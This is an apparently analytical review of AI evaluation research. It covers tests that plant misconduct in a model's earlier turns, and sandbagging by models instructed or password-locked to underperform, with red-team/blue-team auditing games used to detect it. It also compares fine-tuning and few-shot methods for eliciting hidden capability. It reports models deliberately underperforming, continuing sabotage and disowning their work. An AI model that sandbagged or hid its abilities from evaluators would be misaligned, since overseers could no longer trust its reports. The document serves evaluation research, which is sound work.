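A model might also behave well because it detects that someone else wrote its earlier turns. A developer could then overestimate how well it would behave after its own misconduct. When Wang and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 afterwards whether it had written the earlier messages, it answered no for 88% of the transcripts.

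The 88% figure is hard to interpret. The question mentioned that text might have been inserted, which may have prompted the answer. Opus 4.5 might also have disowned misconduct of its own, but this was not tested because it is difficult to get current models to produce such transcripts themselves. On ordinary software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successful work, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim successful work than failures.

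To get a proper control, Wang and colleagues tested harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie or blockbuster games. They kept questions that the model answered consistently across seven wordings, then planted text arguing for the other answer. Opus 4.5 identified this text as foreign in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on how they inserted it, and never misidentified its own text as foreign. With planted reasoning, it returned to its usual answer in 48.6% of cases. Across models and conditions, recognising the text and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.08).

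Resistance rose further when the planted reasoning concerned ethics or power-seeking, from 48.7% to 86.8% in Opus 4.5, but recognition of the planted text fell almost to chance. Among 493 responses that resisted planted text on these topics, essentially none identified it as someone else's. The model usually objected to the question or treated the earlier text as its own mistake.

This suggests that a model can reject misconduct without noticing that the transcript is artificial, so the good scores of recent models may be genuine. However, the short questions differ greatly from an agent's transcript. Warning models in advance that their text might be planted increased recognition and resistance, so awareness can affect the result. Accidental formatting may also reveal that text was planted. In one of the software tests, the evaluation tool had added hidden tags to messages from GPT-5.2,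 and Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a reason to think the messages were not its own.

### From false answers to a deceptive model

A higher rate of false answers after false examples is weak evidence that a model is more deceptive. A model that learns better from its prompt will also learn errors better, as text-davinci-002 did when Wei and colleagues reversed the labels in its prompt. Ranking models by accuracy after false examples could therefore penalise those best at in-context learning.

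Better evidence would show that the model gives the right answer when asked separately and that its false answers depend on what it could gain from them. An evaluator could keep the examples fixed and vary whether a false answer helps the model reach a goal or whether the user can check the answer. Neither *TruthfulQA* nor *Overthinking the Truth* varied the incentive in this way. Sandbagging would meet this standard if a model scored low on purpose to avoid some consequence.

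In the transcript test, a model that hides sabotage from a user deceives the user, whether or not it would have started the sabotage itself. I think continuing bad behaviour is a risk whatever the model's motive, because an agent may take over another model's unfinished work, or drift into misconduct and then read its own record of it. Wang and colleagues designed the test partly to measure whether a model would correct itself after its own misconduct.

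The continuation rate then has a direct practical meaning. If a model continues misconduct with probability *c* at every step, the expected number of further bad steps is

$$c + c^2 + c^3 + \dots = \frac{c}{1-c}$$

This gives 0.06 further bad steps for GPT-5.2, 0.32 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.72 for Claude 3 Haiku. The true figures could be higher, because every bad step adds another example to the prompt. The overall risk also depends on how often misconduct begins, and measuring that requires a separate test with a clean history.

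The source of the planted turns should match the expected use. Transcripts written by Gemini 2.5 Pro are a reasonable stand-in for work that one model hands to another, but they are less suitable for predicting how a model would respond to its own misconduct. However, in the preference experiments, a writing style other than their own mainly affected whether Anthropic's models recognised the text and had little consistent effect on whether they resisted it.

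## Sandbagging models given correct examples in the prompt or in training

An evaluator who suspects a model of sandbagging can use correct examples to try to bring out any ability it is holding back. The evaluator can put the examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting) or fine-tune the model on them. Fine-tuning has generally worked better, though few-shot prompting outperformed it in one recent comparison. Fine-tuning also raises the scores of some models that were not sandbagging.

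### Five correct examples against an instruction to fail

The simplest way to make an ordinary model sandbag is to instruct it to do badly. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave such instructions to four open models and tested them on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question. As baselines for a new elicitation method, they also put five correctly answered questions in the prompt and, separately, fine-tuned the models on four correctly answered questions.

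Subtracting the reported changes from the final scores gives each model's starting accuracy. The fine-tuning column shows the mean of five runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Model | Told to underperform | With five correct examples | Change in points | After fine-tuning on four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25% | 73.00% | +45.75 | 63.55% (19.33) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.25% | 51.33% | +4.08 | 62.40% (7.35) |
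| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.50% | 20.00% | +3.50 | 74.45% (11.63) |
| Mistral-24B | 24.25% | 15.58% | −8.67 | 68.05% (9.43) |

Llama's fine-tuning result comes from LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The other three results come from training all the weights.

Correct examples in the prompt made a large difference only for Qwen3, which then scored almost as if it hadn't been told to fail. The gap between models was wider on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, where Qwen3 gained 69 points and Mistral lost 10. The examples showed an assistant answering correctly, but the instruction was to answer incorrectly, and the models differed in which they followed. Model size doesn't explain this, because Qwen3 is between Mistral and Llama.

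Fine-tuning gave more even results. All four models ended between 62% and 74%, although they had started as much as 31 points apart. In Llama, five examples in the prompt recovered 3.5 points while fine-tuning recovered 58, so an evaluator who used only few-shot prompting would have missed nearly all of the model's hidden ability.

With only four demonstrations, fine-tuning may have worked fully in most of the Qwen3 runs and failed almost completely in one. Four runs at about 72% and one at about 29%, which is close to the model's score before training, would produce the reported mean and standard deviation. Its results on ARC-Challenge fit the same pattern, with four runs near 91% and one near 19%. With sixteen demonstrations, the mean rose to 73.75% and the standard deviation fell to 2 points, matching the result from five examples in the prompt.

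### Why a score below 25% is a sign of knowledge

Llama's starting score was 16.50%, while a model that knew nothing would get about 25% by guessing. To score much lower than that, a model has to recognise the correct answers and avoid them.

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest. When it knows the answer, it deliberately chooses another option with probability *s*. Its accuracy is then

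$$A = k(1-s) + \frac{1-k}{4}$$

If the model avoids every correct answer it can identify, *s* is 1 and the equation becomes *k* = 1 − 4*A*. Llama's score of 16.50% then implies that it could identify at least 34% of the correct answers, and its 6.50% on ARC-Challenge implies at least 74%. These are minimums because a model that sometimes gives a correct answer it has identified must be able to identify more of them to score equally low.

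Llama's score of 16.50% is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores are consistent with a test of 400 questions, on which pure guessing would average 25% with a standard error of about 2.2 points. Llama scored almost four standard errors below that average. An evaluator should still check that the model gave valid answers, because refusals and garbled replies also count as wrong. Favoring one letter could also lower the score if that letter is rarely correct.

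The instructions help to explain such low scores. Niyigaba and colleagues took them from earlier work, including *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024). In one prompt, Tice and colleagues told the model that humanity's future depended on its getting most of the questions wrong. They then added random noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt sandbagging. In Phi-3-medium, the noise multiplied accuracy on science questions by 10.3. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the model must have scored below 10% without the noise.

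Mistral's score fell from 24.25% to 15.58% after five correct examples, but the lower score is stronger evidence of knowledge. It implies that the model knew at least 38% of the answers, whereas the original score gave almost no evidence that it knew any. The examples may have made the task clearer and so helped the model avoid correct answers more reliably. This explanation is a guess, but Mistral's scores fell on all three of the study's tests.

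A score near 25% is harder to interpret. If *s* is 3/4, the equation gives 25% for any *k*, so a model that picks options at random scores the same whether it knows everything or nothing. Qwen3 started at 27.25%, and what it knew became clear only when its score later rose.

### Password-locked models

An instruction to fail is a limited test of elicitation because an evaluator who can see the instruction can delete it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) instead trained the underperformance into the weights. They fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Accuracy with the password shows how much ability there is to recover, so researchers can compare it with the accuracy an elicitation method reaches without the password.

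Greenblatt and colleagues also defined hidden capabilities. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability itself, would make the model exhibit it. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French like a professional, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability the model possesses is *hidden* from an evaluator who doesn't know a prompt that works.

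For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, which is multiple-choice, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. A model can fit four demonstrations by memorising four letters, without changing how it answers other questions.

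With demonstrations from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models became more accurate than Llama-7B but often remained far below their accuracy with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations did not close the gap. This is a problem for testing very capable models, because no better model or human expert may be available to supply examples. If an evaluator can at least recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning can often recover the capability, but it failed when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward.

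Some of the gain from fine-tuning does not depend on correct answers. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on a few of the weak model's poor answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. The effect was small compared with the gain from good demonstrations, but it means that a rise of a few points after training doesn't prove that the model learned from correct examples.

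### Prompting in the auditing game

In practice, an evaluator has no password and doesn't know whether the model is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested this situation. A red team prepared five models, of which two (Cedar and Oak) were password-locked and three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) were benign. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had made any of the five.

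In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It relied mainly on reading transcripts and on prompting, including worked examples and sixteen system prompts. It classified one of the five models correctly. The team found all three benign models suspicious and thought only Cedar was fit to deploy.

Prompting failed to distinguish sandbagging models from benign ones because benign models also improved, sometimes by more than the sandbaggers. Some had a higher median gain than Cedar. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found no significant difference in the average gain from prompting between tasks on which models were sandbagging and tasks on which they weren't. The gains were informative only when they compared each model with the original from which the red team had made it, and an outside evaluator would rarely have a trusted original.

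In the clearest case, Maple, a benign model, won or drew only 5% of its games of noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), but 48% after reading a transcript of one successful game. The blue team mistook this improvement for strong evidence of sandbagging. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so Maple could win by copying the moves in the transcript. The transcript also showed Maple how to format its tool calls, which it had often got wrong. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this wasn't a reasonable prompt, because it supplied the winning moves.

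### One demonstration in training

In the second phase, the blue team could fine-tune the models. For each model and task, it found a question that Claude Opus consistently solved and the tested model consistently failed, and trained the model on one transcript of Opus's solution. The table shows the gains in percentage points, including results that Taylor and colleagues obtained after the game. Bold marks the tasks on which a model was sandbagging by more than five points, and a dash means there was no result:

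| Model | Reasoning puzzles | Coding | Hacking challenges | Graduate-level science | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar (sandbagging) | **+17** | +9 | **+28** | **+17** | **+41** |
| Oak (sandbagging) | +7 | +6 | **+36** | +5 | – |
| Baobab (benign) | 0 | +2 | – | +10 | +70 |
| Maple (benign) | 0 | 0 | – | +5 | +54 |
| Yew (benign) | +6 | 0 | +7 | +9 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B (benign reference) | +10 | +8 | +4 | +6 | +3 |

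The training removed all the sandbagging. On every task where Cedar or Oak had been underperforming, the fine-tuned model did at least as well as the locked model did with its password. The blue team put the probability that Cedar was sandbagging at 25% before it could train the models and at 96% afterwards.

These gains are best-case figures. Taylor and colleagues evaluated each model after 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 passes through the same training transcript and reported the highest of these scores. No reported gain could be negative, because the score before training was included. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the improvement. That might account for a few points in the benign rows, but not for a gain of 28 or 36.

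A gain in accuracy also overstates how much a model was sandbagging. Training on a good example raised Oak's accuracy on the hacking challenges from 28% to 64%. Oak scored 41% with its password, so only 13 of the 36 points gained were sandbagging as the game defined it. Another 15 points were the gap between the unlocked Oak and its original model, Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 56%. The last 8 points, which took Oak above the original, look like the ordinary benefit of the training, since the same training raised the original to 63%.

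Excluding tic-tac-toe, models gained at least 17 points on tasks where they were sandbagging by more than five points, and at most 10 points on the others. A cut-off between 10 and 17 points would have separated the two groups perfectly, but the blue team had no way to know where to put it. Two sandbagging models are also too few to establish a cut-off for future tests. On tic-tac-toe the order was reversed, with two benign models gaining more than Cedar.

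The blue team classified two of the five models correctly. It missed Oak because it ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. It did no training on Yew and continued to think Yew was sandbagging. Even with more time, the team would have found Baobab's 10-point gain in science hard to dismiss.

### Demonstrations from other tasks

Evaluators may lack a good demonstration of the dangerous task they want to test, and might prefer to train the model on a harmless task instead. Whether that works depends on how wide a range of tasks the model sandbags on.

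Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and demonstrations from one task raised its scores on others. Training on a single science question raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its score on tic-tac-toe to 100%. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges. A demonstration from the reasoning puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not improve its score on the hacking challenges. The blue team had tried demonstrations from the puzzles and from coding, seen no gain on other tasks, and become less suspicious of Oak.

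This seems to conflict with an earlier result from Greenblatt and colleagues, in which training locked models on demonstrations from one subject usually restored performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. But those models were underperforming in every subject, including the one the demonstrations came from. Demonstrations from a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking process were no more efficient at unlocking the model. Niyigaba and colleagues' results also fit this account. Four demonstrations from MMLU raised Mistral's average on ARC-Challenge from 16.50% to 86.10%, presumably because the instruction to fail had applied to both tests.

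A correct demonstration therefore seems to work when it contradicts what the model would otherwise have done. If Oak already tries its best on reasoning puzzles, training on a solved puzzle has nothing to correct. This matters for safety tests because a model might hide only its dangerous abilities. Harmless demonstrations could leave that model's score unchanged and make it look incapable.

The blue team also trained the models on about 4,000 examples of answering harmful requests, a method that had exposed hidden ability in earlier studies. None of the models improved and most scores fell, so this training was less effective than a single solved problem from the tested task. Taylor and colleagues point out that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the test questions.

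### Removing sandbagging without detecting it

Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. To remove it, an evaluator only has to make sure that no model ends the test performing below its real ability. Detection also requires the evaluator to avoid flagging models as sandbaggers when they improved for other reasons.

The distinction often doesn't matter for a capability evaluation. Baobab's extra 10 points in science were a false alarm for the blue team but still useful information about what Baobab could do. One worked problem can't teach a model graduate-level physics and chemistry, so most of the gain beyond selection effects must have come from knowledge Baobab already had. As in other capability tests, the higher score is the one to use unless the demonstration reveals the answer, as it did in tic-tac-toe.

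Detecting sandbagging matters because it is also a propensity. A developer that knows a model hides its abilities has reason to distrust the model's other results, including those for which no demonstrations exist. But gains from training are a weak basis for concluding that a model sandbags, even if the test catches every model that does. If 5 models in 100 sandbag and the test wrongly flags a fifth of the others, it will flag 24 models, 19 of them wrongly. These rates are illustrative, since a game with three benign models can't provide a reliable false-alarm rate.

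Fine-tuning isn't always an option. An outside evaluator may not have permission to train the model, and open-ended work such as research may have no agreed correct answer to demonstrate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts could disrupt its reasoning and lower its score. Few-shot prompting is an obvious fallback in these cases, so it is important to know when it works.

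### When the prompt beats fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues reported that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough to unlock a model, while fine-tuning usually closed most of the gap. Niyigaba and colleagues found the reverse on two password-locked versions of Mistral. They also tested two *circuit-broken* versions, which had received further training intended to make elicitation harder. The table shows accuracy, with standard deviations in brackets for the fine-tuning runs:

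| Model | Five examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning all weights | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57.8% | 28.2% (17.1) | 39.2% (11.9) |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 51.4% | 17.8% (4.2) | 21.5% (11.0) |
| Circuit-broken, base | 26.8% | 58.4% (2.3) | 55.2% (5.2) |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 28.1% | 29.4% (10.7) | 34.0% (10.6) |

Examples in the prompt worked much better than fine-tuning in both password-locked models. Fine-tuning was clearly better only in the circuit-broken base model. In the circuit-broken instruction-tuned model, its advantage was smaller than the spread between runs.

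The length and number of demonstrations may explain part of the conflict. Taylor and colleagues trained on whole transcripts, which gave the model a long chain of correct steps to imitate. Niyigaba and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, with four demonstrations per run in their main experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred demonstrations to unlock a model on MMLU, so four was far too few by that standard.

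That can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of fine-tuning brought the circuit-broken base model to 58.4% with little variation. Perhaps the circuit-broken model failed in ways that a few examples could easily correct, such as giving unusable answers, while the password-locked model was already giving valid answers but choosing the wrong ones. An evaluator could check this by reading the answers from before and after training.

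Some of the disagreement may come from comparing a best case with an average. Niyigaba and colleagues averaged their five runs and chose their settings on a separate set of MMLU questions. For the password-locked base model, the mean of 28.2% and standard deviation of 17.1 would fit one run that reached about 59% and four that stayed near 20%. Other patterns are possible, but the runs must have differed greatly, and a researcher who reported the best one might have called fine-tuning a success. Taylor and colleagues reported the best epoch of each run. They also adjusted the learning rate by hand for each model until it mastered the training question partway through.

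The locked model in the newer study may also have been easier to unlock with few-shot prompting. A password-locked model learns to underperform on prompts like those in its training data, and adding five solved questions can make a test prompt look quite different from those prompts. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues included a correct example in the prompts they used for locking, so their model learned to give poor answers even after seeing a good one. The success of five-shot prompting on one locked model therefore depends partly on how its developers locked it, and may not carry over to another.

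A direct comparison would give the same locked models the same demonstrations, either in the prompt or in training, and vary the number of demonstrations from one to several hundred. It would include both short and long answers and report every run. Until someone does this, an evaluator with enough access should try both methods. A higher score with either method is evidence of ability that the plain test missed, while a failure of both is weaker evidence that the ability is absent.

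### How closely artificial sandbaggers resemble real ones

All the models in these comparisons underperformed because researchers told or trained them to. A model that underperformed without being told or trained to might respond quite differently to correct examples.

Password-locked models are probably easier to unlock than real sandbaggers would be. Their underperformance follows a simple rule, while a real sandbagger's might depend on many features of the situation. Greenblatt and colleagues also trained most of their locked models to do especially well with the password, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. Tice and colleagues add that fine-tuning tends to change a model only slightly, so more fine-tuning might easily undo a lock made that way. They doubt that the same remedy would work on sandbagging that developed over the whole course of training.

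One experiment supports this concern but suggests that the difference may be modest. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the start. These models needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that acquired the lock later, but the number was still small. The models had only 18 million parameters and applied simple functions to strings of digits, so the result may not hold for frontier models.

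A real sandbagger might recognise the examples used for elicitation as training, answer well on tasks that resemble them, and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues' models had no such strategy. They also didn't have to work out when to fail, because the red team had trained the behaviour in directly. A model that has to reason about whether to sandbag may reveal its plan in its written reasoning, which would make it easier to catch than Cedar. Results from the artificial models could therefore understate or overstate how hard real sandbagging is to counter, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

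Models can also underperform without a lock or an instruction to fail. Tice and colleagues had Mistral Large look through some files before answering a maths question. The system prompt encouraged it to do its best, but the files included a developer's note that the model would not be deployed if it did too well. Mistral Large underperformed, and adding noise to its weights raised its accuracy by about half. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, also found that the context around a test can induce models to sandbag.

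These cases resemble what evaluators worry about more closely than a password does, and correct demonstrations might work differently in them. Adding five solved problems to the prompt would not remove the developer's note or any reason it gave the model to fail. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer well despite such notes, or to answer well only on problems that look like the training example. Repeating the comparison with the note in the files would help show which of these happens. Qwen3 and Mistral would be good models to start with because the same five examples had opposite effects on them.

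## Capability scores with and without worked examples

Evaluators also include correct examples in prompts for ordinary models that are not hiding capabilities. This usually raised older models' scores, but in many recent models it makes little difference or lowers the score. Some of the remaining gains come from how the scoring software parses the answers.

### Why benchmarks came with fixed examples

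The convention of putting worked examples in the prompt dates from base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model given only an exam question may continue with a second question or a discussion of the first. If a few solved questions come before it, the model is much more likely to give a short answer in the right format. MMLU, for instance, comes with five solved questions for each of its 57 subjects.

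A fixed set also makes scores easier to compare between laboratories, since neither has better examples if both use the same five questions. Comparisons between models can still be unfair, because an order of examples that suits one model can be bad for another.

Instruction-tuned models can be told which format to use, so they no longer need worked examples to show it, but some evaluations still include them. The results table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for example, lists a three-shot score for DROP, a reading test.

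### Worked solutions in mathematics

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether worked solutions still help models with mathematics. They used 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 5,000 high-school competition problems from MATH. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. They left out base models, which had often repeated themselves or failed to follow instructions in early trials.

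Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using mathematical markup. But for GSM8K, common evaluation software took the last number in the reply as the answer. In one case, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, and the software recorded 12. This error most affected replies to prompts without worked examples. The worked examples ended with "So the answer is" and the number, and a model that copied this ending usually got credit for a correct answer.

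Cheng and colleagues confirmed that the closing phrase mattered by replacing parts of the eight standard examples with "xxx". When they replaced both the questions and the working but kept the closing phrase, the examples still improved accuracy slightly. When they replaced the closing phrase too, accuracy fell to the level without examples. Part of the apparent gain in mathematical ability therefore came from a phrase that contained no mathematics.

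Once the software read the boxed number, prompts without examples scored highest. That comparison unfairly favored them, because only they got the corrected scoring. The later experiments corrected the scoring for every condition, so they are better evidence. In these, Cheng and colleagues chose eight examples by seven methods, including random choice, similarity to the test question and complexity of the solution. The strong models mostly did as well or better without examples. The few gains from examples for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K were around 0.2 percentage points, or two or three questions.

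Worked solutions clearly raised the corrected accuracy of three weaker models, Llama-3.2-1B and the older Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B, but not that of Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-1.5B. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the two older models are larger than the two that didn't benefit. Newer models have probably seen so many worked solutions in training that eight more add nothing.

Worked examples with better solutions helped only slightly. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-Max generally led to higher scores than the standard eight examples, and Qwen2.5-72B scored higher on MATH with six examples from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. Most other combinations did not beat prompting without examples.

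### Whether strong models ignore the examples

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore worked solutions. When they replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", accuracy usually changed little. But the intact examples hadn't improved on the plain prompt, so there was little benefit to lose. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B's attention weights on the examples were low while it wrote its answers, though this is weak evidence that the examples had no influence.

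Their own error counts suggest that the examples do have an influence. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without eight examples, another 92 wrong only without them, and another 91 wrong only with them. Its accuracy was therefore about 86% in both conditions, but about half of its errors in each were on questions it got right in the other. It answered 1,228 of the 1,319 questions correctly, or 93%, under at least one of the two prompts. This figure allows two attempts per question, so it isn't comparable with either single score, but it shows that many answers can change while the average stays the same.

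Any edit to a prompt can alter a model's reasoning, so the changes in its answers may not come from the mathematics in the examples. Running the same questions with eight irrelevant paragraphs instead would show how much of the change is due to the edit itself rather than the mathematics.

### Three small models on five tasks

Newer evidence comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, who compared prompts with no examples and with three successful solutions chosen at random for each question. The table shows average scores over five runs, in per cent, without and then with examples:

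| Task | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 83.2 → 79.8 | 67.7 → 77.9 | 87.5 → 68.1 |
| Following unusual instructions | 32.4 → 30.5 | 39.8 → 34.6 | 28.5 → 26.5 |
| Questions that draw on several documents | 38.0 → 37.6 | 33.8 → 32.6 | 23.1 → 27.1 |
| Finding a name between two others in a list | 31.3 → 46.1 | 79.3 → 80.5 | 62.0 → 49.5 |
| Multi-step tasks in simulated apps | 21.6 → 23.1 | 25.2 → 26.7 | 26.4 → 28.5 |

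Worked examples raised seven of the fifteen scores and lowered the other eight. The two largest changes in mathematics scores were in opposite directions, and neither seems to reflect a change in mathematical ability.

Gemma often left its answer unboxed. Zhang and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, look for a final answer in the replies that the software had marked wrong, and Gemma's score without examples rose from 67.7% to 91.1%. This check couldn't lower the score, and the second model may have corrected a few answers, but a 23-point increase is too large to dismiss. They didn't rescore the replies that followed the three examples. Still, the 10-point gain from examples is less than half of what the plain prompt lost to formatting, so formatting could account for the whole gain.

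Ministral often answered one of the three examples instead of the test problem. In 15.1% of its replies, the answer was wrong and matched an example's answer. When Zhang and colleagues instead retrieved three examples from problems that the model had sometimes failed, this share rose to 64.3% and accuracy fell to 26.5%. Accuracy was 19 points lower than without examples in the first case and 61 points lower in the second, so answering the examples could explain most of both losses. Ministral could presumably still solve the test problems when it attempted them.

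Prompt length contributed to the problem. The three retrieved examples made the prompt about 11,100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with about 3,900 for the random ones. Using only one retrieved example cut the prompt to about 3,800 tokens and raised accuracy back to 68.5%. An evaluator who sees accuracy drop after adding examples should therefore check which question the model answered before judging its ability.

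### Reasoning models

*DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's paper on its 2025 reasoning model, reports that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" the model's performance. It recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format instead. The paper gives no numbers for this comparison. Later tests show that whether examples raise or lower performance depends on the task.

In *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in worlds with altered rules, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% without examples and between 88% and 98% with them. Since its score was already perfect, examples could only lower it or leave it unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku had room to improve, but its score on one set of rules fell from 89% to 67% with examples. Qwen-2.5-72B stayed at 97% or above.

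*Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five rating levels rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with thirty. This contradicts the claim that examples "consistently" lower its performance, but the two findings can be reconciled because the line between a four-star and a five-star review depends on convention, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem. Thirty rated reviews show the model where that line falls, which it can't work out from the review alone.

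Difficulty by itself doesn't make examples useful. *LogiNumSynth* (2025) tested six models on artificial problems that combine logic and arithmetic, using zero to five examples, and found no consistent trend. The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus changed by less than 3 points on every measure when given three examples instead of two.

Developers' advice has shifted with the evidence toward fewer examples. Anthropic's older guide, *multishot prompting*, recommended three to five examples and said more would improve performance. Its *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* recommends starting with one and adding others only if the output still falls short. For o-series reasoning models, OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* suggests trying a prompt without examples first. It warns that examples that don't closely match the instructions may produce poor results.

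Anthropic and OpenAI both still include examples in their prompting advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, describes them as one of the most reliable ways to control format, tone and structure, and adds that worked examples influence how Claude reasons about similar problems. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* presents them as a way to steer a model towards a new task. These guides are for people building products, who often care more about consistent output than about a model's highest possible score. The guides also give no measurements, so they are better evidence of what developers have found convenient than of how examples affect benchmark scores.

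### Unfamiliar tasks and worked trajectories

The evidence is mixed for the expectation that examples help most when the format or procedure is new to the model. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) found that sixteen examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of questions about materials science images from 52.17% to 73.52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's results were inconsistent, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples. The paper suggests that the examples brought out specialist knowledge in GPT-4o. They may also have clarified what kind of answer the questions required, and the comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

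The name-finding task in the table shows a similar split. Its wording never changes, so three worked examples should make the procedure clear. Adding them raised Qwen3-8B's score by 15 points but lowered Ministral's by 12.

For agents, the equivalent of a worked solution is a *trajectory*, the full record of actions and results from a completed task. Zhang and colleagues gave agents three successful trajectories before tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps that an agent operates by writing code. Success rates rose in all three comparisons, by 1.4 to 2.0 percentage points (two or three of the 168 test tasks), but none of the gains clearly exceeds the variation between runs. The prompt without trajectories already explained the basic rules of the environment, so agents may have had little left to learn from the trajectories.

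A trajectory can have a much larger effect when the test repeats the same task. In the auditing game's noughts and crosses, for example, a model could win by copying one transcript. Copying works much less well in AppWorld because its tasks differ from one another.

Correct examples can also lower accuracy if they differ systematically from the test questions. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) started with 32 film-review examples and replaced between a quarter and all of them with altered versions. In a sentence calling a film wonderful, for example, they changed "I can say" to "I can't say" and the label from positive to negative. Every example was still correct, but accuracy on ordinary reviews fell, in some cases below the score without examples. They suggest that the model learned the pattern of reversals and applied it to reviews that had none.

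Adding irrelevant numbers to the examples in mathematics problems caused similar losses. The effect was strongest in smaller models, on harder tasks and when more of the examples were altered. Evaluators therefore have to check both that every example is correct and that the examples resemble the test.

### The balance of correct answer positions

In a multiple-choice test, the letters of the correct answers are the labels, so majority-label and recency bias can both apply to them. Five examples with four options can never be balanced. If the position of each correct answer is random, the chance that at least one letter never appears as a correct answer is

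$$1 - \frac{240}{4^5} = 77\%$$

where 240 is the number of ways to fill five places using all four letters. The chance that a single letter is correct in three or more of the five examples is 41%. A fixed set has the same imbalance in front of every question that uses it.

If the examples favour C, the model will do better on questions whose answer is C and worse on the rest. These effects partly cancel when the test is balanced, so the bias may not show in the average score. They matter more when the test is short or the model is guessing on many questions. In the earlier comparison of answer positions, examples that gave only answers made a large difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 but little to newer models.

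An evaluator can easily fix this by using four or eight examples and reordering their options so that each letter is correct equally often, without changing the subject matter. Recency bias requires a second step, such as varying the correct letter in the last example from one test question to the next. The evaluator can then compare accuracy across correct letters to see whether any bias toward particular letters remains.

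### Format, refusal and learning the task

Examples can raise a score because the model starts using the expected format, because it stops refusing, or because it learns something about the task. It helps to write the score as a product:

$$S = a \times c \times f$$

Here *a* is the share of questions the model attempts, *c* is the share of those attempts that are correct, and *f* is the share of correct attempts that the software marks as correct. These terms leave out wrong attempts that the software marks as correct, which matter more in multiple-choice tests.

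**Format.** A gain in *f* reveals a capability the model already had, since the correct answer was already in the reply. With the plain prompt, Gemma had *a* × *c* = 91.1% and *S* = 67.7%, so *f* was about 74%. If the examples left *a* × *c* unchanged, they raised *f* to about 86%. Better scoring recovered more of the lost score than the examples did, and it avoids the side effects of adding text to the prompt.

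When worked examples lead a model to attempt more questions, the gain in its score reveals an existing capability, provided the newly attempted answers are correct. A model that refuses 30% of a set of biology questions and answers 80% of the others correctly scores 56%. If examples reduce refusals to 10% and accuracy on attempted questions stays the same, it scores 72% with no new knowledge. The refusal rate is still informative about the model's propensities, but it shouldn't lower an estimate of what the model can do.

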